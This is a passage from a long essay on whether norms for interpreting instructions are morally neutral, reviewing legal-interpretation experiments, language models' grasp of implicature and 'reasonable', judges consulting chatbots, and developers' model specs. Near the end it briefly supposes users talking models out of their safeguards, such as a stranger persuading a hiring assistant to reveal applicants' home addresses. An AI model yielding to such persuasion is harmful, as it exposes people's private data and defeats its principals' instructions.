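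These are correlations, so students might have decided what the law meant and then come to like the result. Farnsworth and colleagues think this unlikely, because preferences stayed the same whichever version of the question students got. It also made no difference whether the policy question came first. But in the gun case, preference and the wording of the question together explained only about 13% of the variation in students' answers.

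The result for drafters' intent seems to weaken the convention reply, since an assistant also has to work out what an author meant. Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that students projected their own wishes onto imaginary legislators. The students seem to have done the same with judges, because their predictions of court decisions also followed their preferences. But they knew nothing about the legislators beyond the statute, whereas an assistant usually knows something about its manager and can ask her what she meant.

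Students also did more than project their own views. In the "knowingly" case, 79% of those who mildly favoured the defendant thought his reading fitted the ordinary meaning, but only 42% thought it fitted the drafters' intent. Students who favoured the government showed no similar gap. Perhaps people assume that legislators are keener to jail offenders than they themselves are. If so, these students were relying on a belief, correct or not, about someone else's values, as readers can do according to the third premise.

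It is harder to explain why asking about ordinary readers worked so well. False consensus bias should have led students to assume that ordinary readers agreed with them. Farnsworth and colleagues speculate that students idealise legislators and judges but consider ordinary readers slightly duller than themselves, and so fall back on the conventional meaning of the words. False consensus may explain the remaining link between students' preferences and their answers.

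### Hikers and smugglers

In the gun case, the students brought their own opinions about policy. Katz (2026), in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, instead changed the facts of a case to make someone more or less likeable. In one of his four stories, a person leaves plastic dispensers of drinking water outdoors, and readers must decide whether this meets the law's definition of littering. Half the readers learned that the water was for hikers, and half that it was for drug smugglers.

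Another story concerned a law that gives passengers $400 if the "commencement" of their flight is at least eight hours late. The plane left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. In one version, the crew's negligence caused the delay, which seriously inconvenienced a man who rarely complained. In the other, bad weather caused the delay, and the passenger was a habitual complainer who suffered little. Neither set of facts obviously affects when a flight commences.

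Katz randomly assigned each participant to focus on the plain meaning of the text, how the legislature would have wanted it read, or the best policy. He ran the study first with 262 American laypeople and then with 329 legal practitioners in Israel. The table shows how much more support the likeable person got than the unlikeable one, in percentage points.

| | Plain meaning | Legislature's intention | Best policy |
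|---|---|---|---|
| **Laypeople, all four stories** | −1.5 | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| **Practitioners, flight and littering** | 8.6 | 25.0 | 27.9 |

In the other two stories, about a forged visa and a driver who dictated a text message, the practitioners showed no clear bias under any instruction.

Some of these gaps may not be bias, since a reader looking for the best policy could reasonably think that a littering law shouldn't punish people who leave water for hikers. Katz therefore asked the practitioners to explain their decisions, and they gave the sympathetic or unsympathetic facts as a reason in only 36 of 1,316 answers. He takes this as evidence that most were unaware of the influence, though he accepts that some may have known and not said so. Moral considerations affected how the practitioners answered questions about intention and policy much more than how they read the text.

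Katz argues that plain meaning worked because readers who look only at the text have an easier time ignoring everything else. He had other people rate how far the text, the presumed intention and the presumed policy settled each case, with the sympathetic details removed, and they did not find the text any clearer. He gave participants no records of what the legislators had said, so people in the intention and policy groups had to guess. Good evidence of a law's purpose might have narrowed the gaps.

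Katz's result is hard to reconcile with the gun case, where asking about the ordinary meaning of the text did little to keep preferences out. The most likely explanation is that the preferences were of different kinds. Who will drink the water is a detail that someone checking a definition of litter can set aside. A student with a firm opinion on whether dealers who barter guns deserve longer sentences will find it harder to ignore, because that is very nearly the same question as whether bartering a gun counts as "using" it. If that's right, reading closely keeps an assistant's preference for one applicant over another from affecting its interpretation, but does less to keep out its general views about who deserves a job.

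Asking about ordinary readers also has a drawback, because an assistant, like the shopper with a spouse's list, is trying to work out what one particular person meant. Ordinary readers matter more for a job advertisement, but even they don't always give words their everyday meanings. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* reports studies suggesting that being faithful to how ordinary people understand words also requires attention to technical meanings.

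### Breaking a rule and breaking its words

"He broke the rule" can mean that the rule's words cover what he did, but people also say it to blame him. An experiment that asks only whether someone broke a rule can therefore find that moral views affect people's answers, even if those views barely affect how people understand the words.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, ran four studies in Portuguese, mostly with Brazilians. In one, a restaurant owner bans dogs after a customer's dog runs around barking, to spare other customers the nuisance. Ninety percent of participants said that a woman broke the rule by bringing in a silent, toy-like dog in her purse. Only 27% said so about a robot dog that behaved like a real one, although participants thought it would bother people more than the dog in the purse. For a guide dog, 48% said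 that its owner broke the rule.

In another study, Struchiner and colleagues used four rules, including one against wearing shoes in a house. A guest who wears brand-new shoes indoors breaks the letter of that rule without dirtying the floor, while one who comes in barefoot after walking through mud follows the letter but defeats the purpose. The researchers estimated a 62% chance that a participant would see a violation when someone broke only the letter, and a 22% chance when someone defeated only the purpose. This supports Hart's side of his debate with Fuller, but the result depended on what other questions participants had to answer.

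In a later study, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When they were not also asked to judge blame, breaking the rule's letter and defeating its purpose both averaged about 3.5. When they were asked, the average for breaking the letter rose to 4.6, while the average for defeating the purpose stayed at 3.5. Being asked about blame separately seems to have led people to interpret "broke the rule" more literally.

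Struchiner and colleagues see two possible explanations for this, and their data fit both. The ordinary concept of a rule may have a moral part as well as a textual one. Or it may be purely textual, and people who can't say elsewhere that someone did nothing wrong say it by denying that he broke the rule. The second explanation would suit the convention reply better, because the moral judgment would then be added to the reading, and a careful questioner could separate the two.

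One of their results suggests that such a separation is possible. They wrote 24 borderline stories, including one in which Felipe dictates a text message while driving and causes a serious accident. The law forbids sending text messages while driving. One group judged whether he had broken the law, another whether he had sent a text message while driving, and a third whether he deserved moral criticism. Across the stories, judgments about whether the rule was broken correlated with judgments about whether its words applied (0.55) and with judgments about blame (0.61). The correlation between the last two was only 0.28, too weak to distinguish from zero with 24 stories. People who only had to say whether Felipe sent a text message were apparently not just expressing disapproval of him. But each group gave only about ten ratings per story, and the data are compatible with a true correlation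 as high as 0.6.

Struchiner and colleagues call judgments made without the question about blame "spontaneous", though nobody rushed the participants. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues tested the effect of speed in *Moral appraisals guide intuitive legal determinations* (2023), which reports six experiments with 2,473 people. Participants' verdicts depended partly on what they thought of the rule's purpose, whether the person being judged was blameworthy for some unrelated reason, and what that person knew at the time. In two of the experiments, some participants had to decide quickly and others had to wait first. Time pressure made people depart more from the literal reading, and a chance to reflect made them depart less.

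That is encouraging for the third premise, because an influence that fades with thought is an avoidable part of reading. But not every departure from the letter is a hasty mistake. Fuller's judge, for example, thinks carefully before releasing the passenger who fell asleep at the station.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that moral considerations also influence whether people call a side effect intentional. He described a company chairman who starts a programme to raise profits, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Of the people asked, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and he was just as indifferent, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

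Knobe's participants were judging what the chairman did, not what his words meant, so the finding doesn't show that people need moral judgment to work out what a speaker intended. If the manager asks for applicants with at least ten years' experience, knowing that this will shut out younger people and not caring, her colleagues may disagree about whether she excluded the young intentionally, but they will all know which applicants she asked for. Knobe's finding matters more if an instruction contains the word "intentionally", as in a hiring policy that forbids anyone to "intentionally disadvantage" a group.

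### Whether judges do better

Professionals may learn to keep their values out of their reading in a way that law students and volunteers have not. Katz describes experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016), who used two ambiguous rules to test for political bias. Laypeople and law students interpreted the rules in favour of people who shared their politics, but judges and lawyers did not.

Judges did less well in other experiments that Katz reviews. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) asked judges whether an immigrant who pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport had forged an identity document. Half read that he had come to track down a person who stole from a drug cartel, and half that he had come to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. His motive affected their answers, although it has no bearing on what counts as forgery. In a study by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), judges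 upheld one defendant's conviction much more often than another's, although the differences between the two men were legally irrelevant. The precedent the judges received had no such effect. In their written reasons, they cited law and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

Yet Klerman and Spamann (2022) found no effect of sympathy among 61 federal judges who decided a routine car accident case. Judges may have learned to guard against political bias more than against pity, or sympathy may have less influence in some kinds of cases. There are too few studies to tell which explanation is right.

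Experiments with invented cases also can't show how judges behave in court. In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that whenever a judge relies on a canon of interpretation to decide an appeal, an equally applicable canon would virtually always support the opposite result. Later critics have accused judges of choosing canons and dictionary definitions to suit the outcome they want. If judges do this, norms for reading a statute would have little influence on the result, however widely people shared them.

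Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, tested that accusation with 180 real disputes. In each, a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning while relying on one canon at the expense of another. Martínez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers how they would interpret the disputed words. About three quarters of participants tended to favour the same reading, and the court had adopted that reading in about four out of five disputes. If judges had chosen canons to suit wishes unrelated to the words, they would have matched the majority only about half the time. Martínez concludes that judges who say they are following the text mostly try to, though imperfectly.

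The figures are strong evidence against the view that canons only disguise judges' preferences, but they don't show that the judges read neutrally. Judges and participants may have wanted the same outcomes, and a judge may be more inclined to appeal to plain meaning when the words support the result she prefers. In the remaining fifth, about 36 disputes, a court called a meaning plain and most readers disagreed.

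Farnsworth and colleagues found that students' answers about ordinary readers were less biased, but couldn't tell whether those answers were right, since any real readers would have preferences of their own. Martínez also helped with this problem by giving lawyers an incentive to predict which reading most participants would choose. The lawyers were correct about as often as the courts had matched the majority. Asking how other people would understand the words therefore usually produces an answer that is accurate as well as less partisan.

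The US Supreme Court seems to be an exception. Katz cites a study by Brudney and Ditslear (2005) of 632 of its workplace decisions, in which liberal justices used canons about language to support liberal results and conservative justices used them to support conservative ones. Farnsworth and colleagues looked at criminal cases since 1953 on which the justices disagreed. How often a justice voted for the government in constitutional cases had a correlation of 0.94 with how often he or she did so in cases about statutes and other rules. No known theory of interpretation would make someone read such different texts with such similar results. The legal materials are least conclusive in these cases, so the findings show how justices vote when shared norms don't settle the answer, but are weak evidence about routine cases.

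### Literal meaning as a meeting point

Most of these experiments asked people to interpret a text on their own. Outside the laboratory, readers often care whether others will interpret it the same way, as when residents want to know what a park rule allows. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, studied how this concern affects interpretation. Their research included 5,794 people and a survey experiment across 15 countries.

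When deciding what violated a rule, survey participants tended to give more weight to the rule's wording than to its purpose. This tendency varied markedly in strength between countries because moral views of the conduct influenced verdicts to different degrees. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral views altogether. Either legal work teaches people to do this or it attracts people who already do. In earlier research by Farnsworth and colleagues, a year of law school did not significantly change how much students' preferences affected their readings, so if training is the cause, it probably takes longer than a year.

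Hannikainen and colleagues then had people play a two-player game without communicating. Players with an incentive to give matching answers kept closer to the literal meaning. The researchers think literal meaning acts as a focal point, an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out.

Simple arithmetic shows why players who want to match each other's answers could favor a rule's words over its purpose. Suppose 60% of people think that certain conduct defeats the rule's purpose and 40% think it doesn't. If two players picked at random both answer by purpose, they match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If 90% of people agree about whether the rule's words cover the conduct, two players who answer by the words match 82% of the time. A player who wants to match should therefore follow the words, even if she thinks the result is wrong. Neither player needs an opinion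 about the purpose.

The advantage depends on people agreeing more about the words than about the morals, and sometimes they agree more about the morals. Katz mentions a man who smokes just outside a restaurant that bans smoking inside, so that his smoke drifts in. In ratings that Struchiner and colleagues collected, people disagreed much more about whether he had broken the rule's words than about whether he deserved criticism. The standard deviations, a measure of spread, were 2.4 for the words and 1.0 for criticism on a seven-point scale. Two players trying to match each other's answers would probably do better here by going by whether he deserved blame.

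McAdams and Nadler found something similar about law in general. They argue that a law can change behaviour just by making one outcome stand out, apart from any threat of punishment or respect for authority. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, they held both constant and found that a legal rule in a property dispute influenced people only if the situation had an element of coordination. Written words may therefore help people mainly when they need to reach the same answer.

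Coordination can also leave one side worse off. Ubertone's *Can Legal Interpretation Be a Coordination Game?* describes two neighbours with a sick tree between their properties. A contract says who must pay for its care, but each neighbour reads it as making the other pay. If they can't agree on a reading, the tree will fall and damage both properties, so each would rather accept the other's reading than have no agreement. The manager and the assistant who prefer different deadlines are in the same position. If the literal meaning stands out, the neighbours may settle on it and save the tree, but one of them will have to pay.

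### Choosing the letter in order to agree

A defender of the convention reply might propose that an assistant read literally whenever people disagree morally, since the literal meaning doesn't depend on either side's moral views. Struchiner and colleagues quote a respectable argument that supports this, from the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who hold that even people who sincerely wanted to do right would need definite rules, because they would disagree about what is right. On this view, literal rules make up for what people don't know.

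Following the letter of a rule is not necessarily a moral choice. The players in the game had an incentive to match each other, and following the literal wording was a good way to do it. The choice becomes a moral one when the result affects other people. Suppose a company's hiring policy excludes anyone who worked for a competitor in the past year, because the committee that wrote it wanted to avoid disputes over trade secrets. One applicant spent the summer washing dishes in a competitor's canteen. The staff agree that he worked for a competitor but disagree about whether it would be fair to exclude him.

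The assistant can exclude the dishwasher without any opinion about what he deserves, like the clerk who checks the date on a claim. Whoever told it to follow the letter made the moral choice. That choice has good reasons behind it, since applicants can tell in advance whether they qualify, and a reader who tried to go by purpose might favour the people she liked, as Katz's participants did. But these are reasons about how to treat applicants, and the dishwasher could reasonably object that he is being turned away to give everyone else certainty.

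Still, whether to follow the letter of a policy is a different moral question from the one that divided the staff. A person can think that companies should apply their policies as written while having no view about canteen workers. People on both sides of a dispute may accept the letter as their second choice, which lets them avoid deciding who is right. For them, the convention reply mostly succeeds.

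The arrangement fails with people who think the result of following a rule's letter is too bad to accept. Nearly everyone would let an ambulance into the park, even though it is a vehicle and, as Struchiner and colleagues point out, makes the accidents the rule was supposed to prevent more likely. That exception is easy to make because so few people dispute it. A reader who makes exceptions only where everyone agrees can avoid most moral disputes, but she must first judge how far people agree, and the survey across 15 countries suggests that this varies by country.

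Nobody can apply "keep it fair" or a ban on "unreasonable" searches from the words alone. Katz chose terms that seem clear until an awkward case arises, such as "commencement of flight". He left it to later research to test whether attention to the text would reduce bias with words like "reasonable" and "unconscionable", which legislators leave vague on purpose.

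## What language models learn about meaning from data

The fourth premise of the convention reply is that an AI system can learn interpretive norms from data. Language models are a good test of this premise because nobody programs the rules of conversation into them, so whatever they learn about what people mean comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on examples of instructions and on people's ratings of its answers.

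The premise has held up fairly well. Even models now several years old recovered implicatures nearly as well as people, and at least one newer model is much less sensitive to how a question is worded, though its readings still differ from people's. But models also use the same methods to learn what people consider reasonable or negligent, so the premise is no evidence that interpretive norms are morally neutral.

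### From predicting text to choosing an answer

Suppose Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says, "I have to work." In most texts with an exchange like this, the next lines make sense only if he isn't coming. Esther says it's a shame, for example, or invites someone else. A model predicts those lines better if it treats Juan's answer as a refusal, so it can learn the implicature without anyone pointing it out.

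A model trained to predict text also learns how often people mean each reading of an ambiguous phrase. Suppose a phrase has two readings, and the text that follows fits reading A in a share *q* of cases. If the model gives A a probability of *p*, its average penalty in training is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. So if speakers mean A 60% of the time, the model does best by giving A a probability of 60%.

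Ratings push the model towards a single answer. Raters typically compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers fit a score to each answer so that the chance of A beating B is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is A's score minus B's. If 60% of raters prefer A, *d* is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.4. A model that only maximised its score would choose A every time. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which preserves some variety, but the model can still give A almost every time when only a modest majority of raters preferred it.

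Developers also have to choose the raters and tell them what makes an answer better. A rater usually didn't write the request, so she relies on her own reading of it to judge whether an answer gives the writer what he wanted. False consensus bias may make her surer of that reading than she should be.

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, found that the kind of further training makes a large difference. They drew 600 exchanges like Esther and Juan's from a public dataset and tested whether models took the reply to mean yes or no, so random guessing would score 50%. They later added GPT-4. These are the scores without any worked examples in the prompt:

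| | Correct |
|---|---|
| **GPT-3, text prediction only** | 57.7% |
| **BlenderBot, further training on dialogue** | 53.4% |
| **Flan-T5, one instruction per set of tasks** | 60.8% |
| **ChatGPT, varied instructions** | 72.1% |
| **GPT-4, varied instructions** | 81.8% |
| **People, on average** | 86.2% |

Further training on conversations didn't seem to help, even though implicature is a feature of conversation. However, BlenderBot was much smaller than GPT-3, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The models that did best had trained on examples that each had its own instruction. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, reached the human level when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so simple yes-or-no implicatures are probably no longer a serious obstacle.

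Language models may still differ from people on less certain inferences. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied conclusions that are likely given what someone has said but don't strictly follow from it. Models that reason in writing before they answer do very well on logic and mathematics, but their judgments about these inferences diverged from people's. Much of what a manager leaves unsaid has to be inferred this way. If she asks for a shortlist of applicants, she probably wants people who could start this year, but that doesn't strictly follow from her request.

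Liu and colleagues found that frontier models did far worse on coding tasks with partial instructions than with full ones. This is weaker evidence about language. The agents could have found the missing requirements in the files or by experiment, so they may have failed because they didn't look.

### Judges who consult chatbots

Some American judges have used language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal terms. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. In his opinion, which appears in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that he asked ChatGPT after his other efforts to define the word had failed, though he had first thought the idea absurd.

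In a later case, Newsom asked three models, ten times each, whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them. The Decoder reported that in the models' answers, the phrase consistently required direct physical contact or a device, which matched the result from dictionaries.

Newsom argued that models train on "a mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people use words. He later described them as an addition to dictionaries, not a replacement.

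Other judges are divided. Lawfare describes three opinions in *Ross v. United States*, a District of Columbia case. The opinion for the court rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, a concurring judge was optimistic about using such models, and the dissenting judge, Joshua Deahl, supported his position with ChatGPT's answers. He had asked it whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm the dog. That question is more about dogs and heat than about the meaning of a word, so a model could answer it correctly and still be a poor guide to ordinary meaning.

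Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested Newsom's argument on the 138 insurance stories that Waldon and colleagues had given to people. They asked 15 models about each story in nine wordings. These included a "yes or no" question about whether the policyholder was covered, the same question with "no or yes", and questions about whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was, or wasn't, covered.

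Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a story produced the same verdict under every wording. This low number partly reflects confusing wordings. A question like "do you disagree that John is not covered?" would confuse many people too, and the people in the original study never had to answer it. GPT-4, which matched people's judgments best, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 stories. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, only a third of the pairings produced the same verdict every time.

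Purushothama and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and suitable responses. The table shows how many of the 138 claims each model judged to be covered under the simplest wording. Most people judged 84 of them to be covered.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | 80 | 0 |
| **Llama 3B** | 127 | 53 |
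| **OLMo 2 7B** | 70 | 53 |
| **Gemma 7B** | 39 | 131 |

If the models had absorbed ordinary meaning from text, tuning should not have moved them so far or in opposite directions. The models are small by current standards, and the researchers chose ones with little further training because Newsom's argument rested on the amount of text. The results count heavily against that argument, but they do not show how much better training could improve a model's reading.

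GPT-4 came closest to people's judgments. With the cut-off that best fitted the human answers, its probabilities identified the majority view in 83% of the stories, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one story that it got wrong, Belinda is insured against damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracks and leaks. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's probabilities strongly favoured coverage. The wording of the prompt may partly explain the error, because it focused on how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub plainly is one. The doubt is about whether paint counts as water.

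### Replies and newer models

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi found that models' answers varied when he tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) replies that he measured how widely the answers spread but not how often the verdict changed, which is what matters to the parties. It also points out that part of his study used questions designed to split people, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The reply is less effective against Purushothama and colleagues, who counted changes of verdict and used stories of varying difficulty.

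Two of them, with Dawson Petersen, tested GPT-5 in 2026 on similar stories and new human judgments. Purushothama and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that, with reasoning turned on, GPT-5's answers were fairly robust to rewording but still didn't correlate well with people's. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) had distinguished these two problems, since the answers of a perfectly consistent model may still not reflect what ordinary readers understand. The GPT-5 result suggests that consistency is improving faster than accuracy, although OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

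A better standard for an assistant may be how well a person reads on someone else's behalf. In the 180 court disputes that Martínez studied, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople in 78% of cases, the courts in 77%, and the average lay participant in about 75%. When asked to predict which reading most others would choose, lay participants were right in only 63% of trials. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a reader as a typical person, which is disappointing if a court wants to replace a survey but quite good for an assistant, since a manager who hired a person would get no better.

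Kruse (2026) gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles of the 2,835 people in Tobia's study of the word "vehicle" and asked it to answer as each of them would. The simulated answers showed no statistically significant difference from the real ones. Tobia's study had been public since 2020, so its results may have been in the model's training data, a concern that Kruse discusses. His finding also covers only one very familiar legal example, while the insurance stories cover many different terms.

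Purushothama and colleagues suggest that models may learn about meaning more from what people write about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than from how people use them. That could explain why the answers about "physically restrained" resembled dictionary definitions. If so, that would be a problem for Newsom, who wanted evidence independent of the dictionary.

Another objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes there is one correct answer. Solan's park visitors were almost evenly divided over "pollution", and a model that answered only "yes" would have hidden the division. Waldon and colleagues found that an earlier model, InstructGPT, predicted more agreement among readers than there was, although giving it a few examples reduced the error. This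 matters for instructions too, because an assistant that detects only one of a request's two common readings has no reason to ask which one the manager meant.

### Moral judgments are learnable too

Ordinary text is full of moral judgments, and models learn these along with interpretive norms. A defender of the convention reply therefore can't show that the norms are morally neutral by pointing out that models learn them without anyone teaching them ethics.

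Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports three studies that compare models with laypeople on legal questions. When judging negligence, people care more about whether others usually take a precaution than about whether it was worth its cost. Models showed the same pattern more strongly. They also reproduced people's judgments about when someone who was lied to still counts as having consented, and they gave great weight to a contract's written terms, as people do. In each area, models followed lay opinion more closely than legal doctrine, though they often exaggerated or understated the size of an effect.

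Almost everyone would agree that consent and negligence are moral matters. If a model can learn how people judge them, learnability can't distinguish conventions from moral norms.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested how language models interpret "reasonable", a word that lawyers leave vague on purpose. They asked 26 models for the reasonable quantity in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also recruited 500 people, and asked about half of them the same questions and the rest what quantity would be ideal. On most questions, the models' typical answers fell within the range of human answers, but the model and human medians sometimes differed greatly.

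| Reasonable quantity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation** | 10 | 90 |
| **Weeks a criminal defendant waits for trial** | 6 | 12 |
| **Minutes a traffic stop takes** | 12 | 15 |
| **Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features** | 15% | 5% |
| **Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors** | 6 | 12 |

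Patel and colleagues conclude that the models tended to favour the government, and perhaps companies. Some of this may simply be recall of US immigration law, which generally allows the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. The question asked for a "legally reasonable" quantity, which could mean either what the law allows or what seems right to an ordinary person. If the models took it the first way and most people the second, part of the gap arose because they interpreted the question differently.

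The models' answers also varied much less than people's did. Their spread differed significantly from the human spread on 20 of the 25 questions, and on most of those it was narrower. For instance, almost all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, as if "reasonable" were a fixed rule. This could result from training on ratings, or from different companies training their models on much of the same text.

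A model can predict what people call reasonable without taking a side, because the prediction only states a fact about them. But suppose a manager asks for an employment contract with "a reasonable non-compete period". If 12 months suits the company and 6 suits its departing staff, even an assistant that has learned both figures perfectly has to put one of them in the draft.

### Whose conventions a model picks up

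A model can learn only from the people whose writing and ratings it is trained on. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* examines how a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The summaries repeatedly shifted the values in the originals, for example by presenting Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. This version had received very little training beyond text prediction, so most of the slant probably came from the text it had learned to predict rather than from ratings.

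The convention reply relies on the norm that a summary should convey what the author meant. GPT-3's summary didn't do this, because the Australian text was not about a threat to liberty. The model seems to have replaced the author's moral outlook with one more common in its training data. GPT-3 is old, so its errors are poor evidence of how often current models do this, but they do show that training on an enormous amount of text doesn't guarantee a neutral reading.

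Differences in conversational custom are harder to spot. A model trained mostly on English data would probably mistake the vague answers of the Malagasy villagers Keenan studied for ignorance, unless it could tell that the local custom applied. It might describe Keenan's findings accurately and still draw the wrong inference in conversation.

Even people who share a language can predict some groups' interpretations better than others'. Martínez found that lawyers correctly predicted the majority interpretation of a disputed text in 73% of trials when the readers were other lawyers, but in only 56% when the readers were laypeople.

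Whose readings a model learns from matters more for some questions than for others. In 94% of Martínez's disputes, most Democrats chose the same reading as most Republicans. Agreement between men and women, and between white and non-white participants, was almost as high. For these texts, it would have made little difference which of those groups a model had learned from.

Judgments of reasonableness may depend more on who makes them. Patel and colleagues found that across all 25 questions, the models' answers resembled those of white, male, older and more educated people slightly more than those of other people. Few of these differences were clear on any single question, and all were much smaller than the gap between models and people in general over how long the government may detain an immigrant. Choosing a more representative group of raters might therefore correct only part of the problem.

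### Correct usage and common usage

A model that only imitates text also learns its mistakes. Demski, in *Learning Normativity*, observes that children hear many mistakes when they learn to speak, yet learn to tell them apart from correct usage. People are also better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, and they follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state. Demski concludes that we can learn a lot about what is correct by observing what is common, but that the two are not the same.

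Corrections and explicit rules help, but teachers make mistakes, and the rules people can state usually have exceptions. Demski therefore wants AI systems to learn norms from usage, feedback and rules together, without treating any one of them as final. On this view, even perfectly predicting what raters will approve is not quite the same as knowing what is correct.

In a language, common usage eventually becomes correct usage. If nearly everyone in an office starts to read "by Friday" as excluding Friday, the old reading will in time become the mistake. People who argue about fairness don't treat it this way. A new manager who thinks it unfair that their firm favours graduates of three universities would still think so if every other employer did the same. So to tell conventions from moral standards, it is better to ask whether a mistake would stop being one if enough people made it than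 to ask whether a model can learn the norm.

Correct usage may not involve any obligation. Reiland (2021) explains in *Linguistic Mistakes* that most philosophers in this debate accept that some uses of a word are correct, but disagree about whether this implies anything about how people ought to use it. The gap between common and correct usage therefore isn't evidence that reading is a moral activity, though it does mean that counting how people have used a word may not settle how to apply it.

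The difficulty is greatest in situations without precedent. The philosopher Saul Kripke, writing about Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers all fit addition, but they also fit a rule he called "quus", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her answers don't show whether 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. In practice everyone says 125, because people find the same continuation natural. A model can learn to continue as people do, which is enough as long as people continue in the same way.

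Past usage sometimes doesn't settle what an instruction means. Suppose a manager's old job advertisement asks for a cover letter "in your own words". An applicant who writes the letter herself has clearly complied, and one who copies a friend's letter has not. Another applicant gives a chatbot two pages of notes and corrects its draft. Some readers will compare this to using a spellchecker and others to hiring a ghostwriter, and both comparisons fit how people used the phrase before chatbots existed. A model trained on those earlier uses may still answer confidently, but the data don't show that its answer is right. An AI assistant can ask the manager whether she wanted to see how applicants write or only what they have to say.

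### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

Learning what people mean doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. He took this as evidence that specifying what people value is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about those values.

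Yudkowsky answered that the hard part is getting something into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder even if the system can predict them. He said prediction was never the problem, a point he repeated in his 2024 note on the Outcome Pump. Another commenter joked that a machine could also find out what is good by phoning a random stranger, and that nobody would call this a solution. A reply pointed out that a stranger would lack the context for the decision, whereas a language model built into the machine could have all of it.

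Barnett's argument is enough to support the convention reply, since the fourth premise is only about learning what people mean. It doesn't settle whether instruction-following is safe. Vojta Kovarik, who also commented on the post, thought that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the open question is whether more powerful ones will do so robustly. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could stop users from talking models out of their safeguards without adding separate filters. If a stranger persuades the manager's assistant to reveal the applicants' home addresses, the assistant may still understand what the manager wanted.

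## How consistently models apply written principles

AI models learn how to read instructions partly from text and ratings. Developers also write documents about how a model should behave, including how it should interpret requests, and use them in training. If models had already learned shared norms for interpreting instructions, different models should apply the same written principle in much the same way.

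In experiments from 2025, models often applied written principles inconsistently. For some principles, they disagreed about most of the ordinary conversations researchers showed them. But much of this disagreement seems to be about whether a principle applies to a conversation at all, which is usually not a moral question.

### What developers write about reading requests

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested the April 2025 version in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. In that version, OpenAI told its models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions and to assume that users have good intentions. OpenAI also compared a model to a conscientious employee, who can politely push back when a request seems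 to go against the user's own interests.

The equivalent document for Claude models is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training and treats as the final authority on what Claude should be like. Anthropic distinguishes between what someone wants from a particular exchange and the deeper aim behind the request. In announcing the constitution, it named three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Since Anthropic is a principal, the constitution is also an instruction that the model has to interpret. It has many authors whom the model can't consult, so it resembles a statute more than a manager's request.

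Suppose a company uses Claude to answer questions from job applicants and tells it to speak only in formal English. An applicant writes in French. The company may have wanted English even for applicants who write in other languages, or it may have wanted a formal tone and never thought about French speakers. Anthropic discusses this kind of case in Claude's constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, advises operators who always want English to add that the instruction applies even if users write in another language.

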